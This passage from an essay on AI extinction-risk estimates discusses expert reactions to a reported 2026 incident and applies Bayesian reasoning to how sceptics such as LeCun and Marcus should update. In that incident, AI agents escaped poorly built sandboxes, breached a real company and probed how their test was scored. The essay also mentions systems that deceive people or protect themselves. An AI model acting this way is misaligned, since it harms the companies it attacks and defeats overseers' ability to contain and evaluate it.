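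The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* describes two different reactions. Bengio, who had taken a middle position in 2019, called the breach a "wake-up call" and expected more like it. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, thought it was a mistake to blame the agents. She argued that when a system deceives people or protects itself, this is evidence about its developer's testing and safeguards, not about "an emergent will by the software".

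LeCun's view is close to Dignum's. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible.

There is a good case that these were ordinary security failures. The test called for hacking, so the agents' hacking is not very surprising. Badly isolated computers also let in human intruders and simple viruses, and engineers know a lot about how to isolate them better. METR's account describes agents trying to find out how a test was scored, which is very different from trying to rule the world. And an agent that escapes from a sandbox still has no obvious way to kill everybody. Someone who thought extinction would require dozens of further steps could reasonably believe that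 this one brings it only slightly closer.

But calling the breach a security failure only settles who was to blame. The likelihood of a catastrophe depends partly on whether developers will be as careless with much more powerful systems, because such carelessness is one of the main ways AI could go wrong. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher agreed with LeCun that AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and considered this one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world".

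LeCun's explanation weakens his own earlier argument. In 2019 he dismissed Russell's robot because its builders would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. In 2026 he says the builders of some of the most capable AI systems designed their safeguards horribly. If this raised the chance of careless developers in the earlier calculation from 5% to 20%, he would still be a sceptic, but his total estimate would roughly triple, from 0.4% to 1.3%.

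The breach also weakens his claim that AI is safe because it lacks a drive to dominate. He may be right that the agents had no such drive, but they still attacked a real company, much as Russell's robot would have pressed its button without one. The breach is also relevant to the off switch, because people noticed and stepped in, but not quickly. Hugging Face reported the breach on 16 July, three days after the attack ended, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

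How much a sceptic should have raised his estimate after the breach depends on what he expected beforehand. Suppose he put the chance of a breach like this by now at 60% if AI is going to turn out safe and 90% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so his estimate should rise from 1% to about 1.5%. If he had expected developers to be careful, he might have put those chances at 10% and 50% instead. The ratio would then be five, and his estimate should rise from 1% to nearly 5%. A sceptic can fairly claim that he learned very little from the breach because he always expected sloppy security, but not if he also claims that his low estimate was based on developers being careful.

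By the same figures, people with high estimates should raise them only slightly after the breach. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, someone at 90% should rise to about 93%.

LeCun could reply that these companies are working on a dead end, and that whoever builds truly powerful AI will use better methods and take more care. He also blames some of the companies' bad decisions on "paranoia" among staff who belong to the effective altruism movement. He made the dead-end argument well before the breach, so he didn't invent it to explain the breach away. But it makes his position harder to check, because failures of present-day systems can't count for much against it. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same difficulty with friendly AI systems, which can't count for much against their position. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu can't easily use LeCun's reply, because their case for safety relies on developers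 learning from current systems.

None of this shows that LeCun reasons from his conclusion. An honest sceptic whose estimate had risen from 0.4% to 1.3% would probably sound unmoved too, so we can learn as little from LeCun's tone as from Yudkowsky and Soares's. His motives don't settle the matter either. The commenter who suspected motivated reasoning also noticed that many AI executives with just as much at stake had spoken publicly about extinction. LeCun returns the accusation, telling Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push".

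### Marcus's move to 3%

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the claim that AI is close to human intelligence, has long thought human extinction unlikely. In his 2023 essay, he found it hard to think of a realistic way for AI to kill everyone, because people are resourceful and live all over the planet. He didn't put much trust in this reasoning, since people had also failed to imagine aircraft and nuclear weapons. He worried more about a catastrophe that killed at least 1% of the population, which he thought much more likely than extinction.

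Gary Marcus considered extinction "vanishingly unlikely" when he debated Liron Shapira in May 2025, in Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025). Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he put his p(doom) at "maybe 3%".

Marcus said he changed his mind after concluding that one powerful and reckless person might accidentally release an AI that did enormous damage. He pointed to Elon Musk, whose company xAI had released Grok 4 and couldn't stop it from praising Hitler. Musk had said he would at least like to be alive to see what AI did, even if it turned out badly. He also hoped to build tens of billions of robots, and the US Defense Department had begun using Grok. Marcus still held his old reasons for optimism, but he raised his estimate to account for this new danger.

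His record isn't perfectly clear. He gave no figure before July 2025, so we don't know how much his estimate rose. Part of the argument wasn't new to him, because in 2023 he had already worried about AI in the hands of a "deranged leader", and he should have counted that worry then. He also thought Musk had almost no chance of getting his robots within a decade, which makes it less obvious where the 3% comes from. The essay ends by warning of "significant harm to the world", which is much broader than extinction. But readers can raise these objections only because he gave a number and his reasons for it.

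### Why a low estimate can look fixed

If "vanishingly unlikely" meant 0.1%, Marcus's odds rose about 31-fold when he moved to 3% two months later. By the 1 in x rule, he should have expected beforehand to have at most about a 3% chance of ever reaching 3%. Equally strong evidence would move someone from 30% to 93%, and we wouldn't call that person's estimate fixed. Marcus's estimate rose by only 2.9 percentage points, and rounded to the nearest 10%, it would have been zero both times.

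Changes in the odds are also hard to see when an estimate of doom is close to 100%, but they are easy to see in the middle of the scale. If Ruth tripled her odds, her estimate would rise from 30% to about 56%, and everyone would notice. It would therefore be unfair to call LeCun or Yudkowsky stubborn because their estimates look steadier than hers.

Changes hidden by rounding can still matter a great deal. If eight billion people face a 0.1% risk of extinction, the expected number of deaths is eight million. At 0.4% it is 32 million, which might justify far more spending on safety even though both risks round to 0%. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% could nearly quadruple and round to only 1%.

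A simple remedy is to ask sceptics for odds. Someone who moves from one in a thousand to one in 250 has clearly changed their mind, and we can ask which of their reasons for expecting safety became weaker. We should instead ask people who think catastrophe is nearly certain for the odds that humanity survives.
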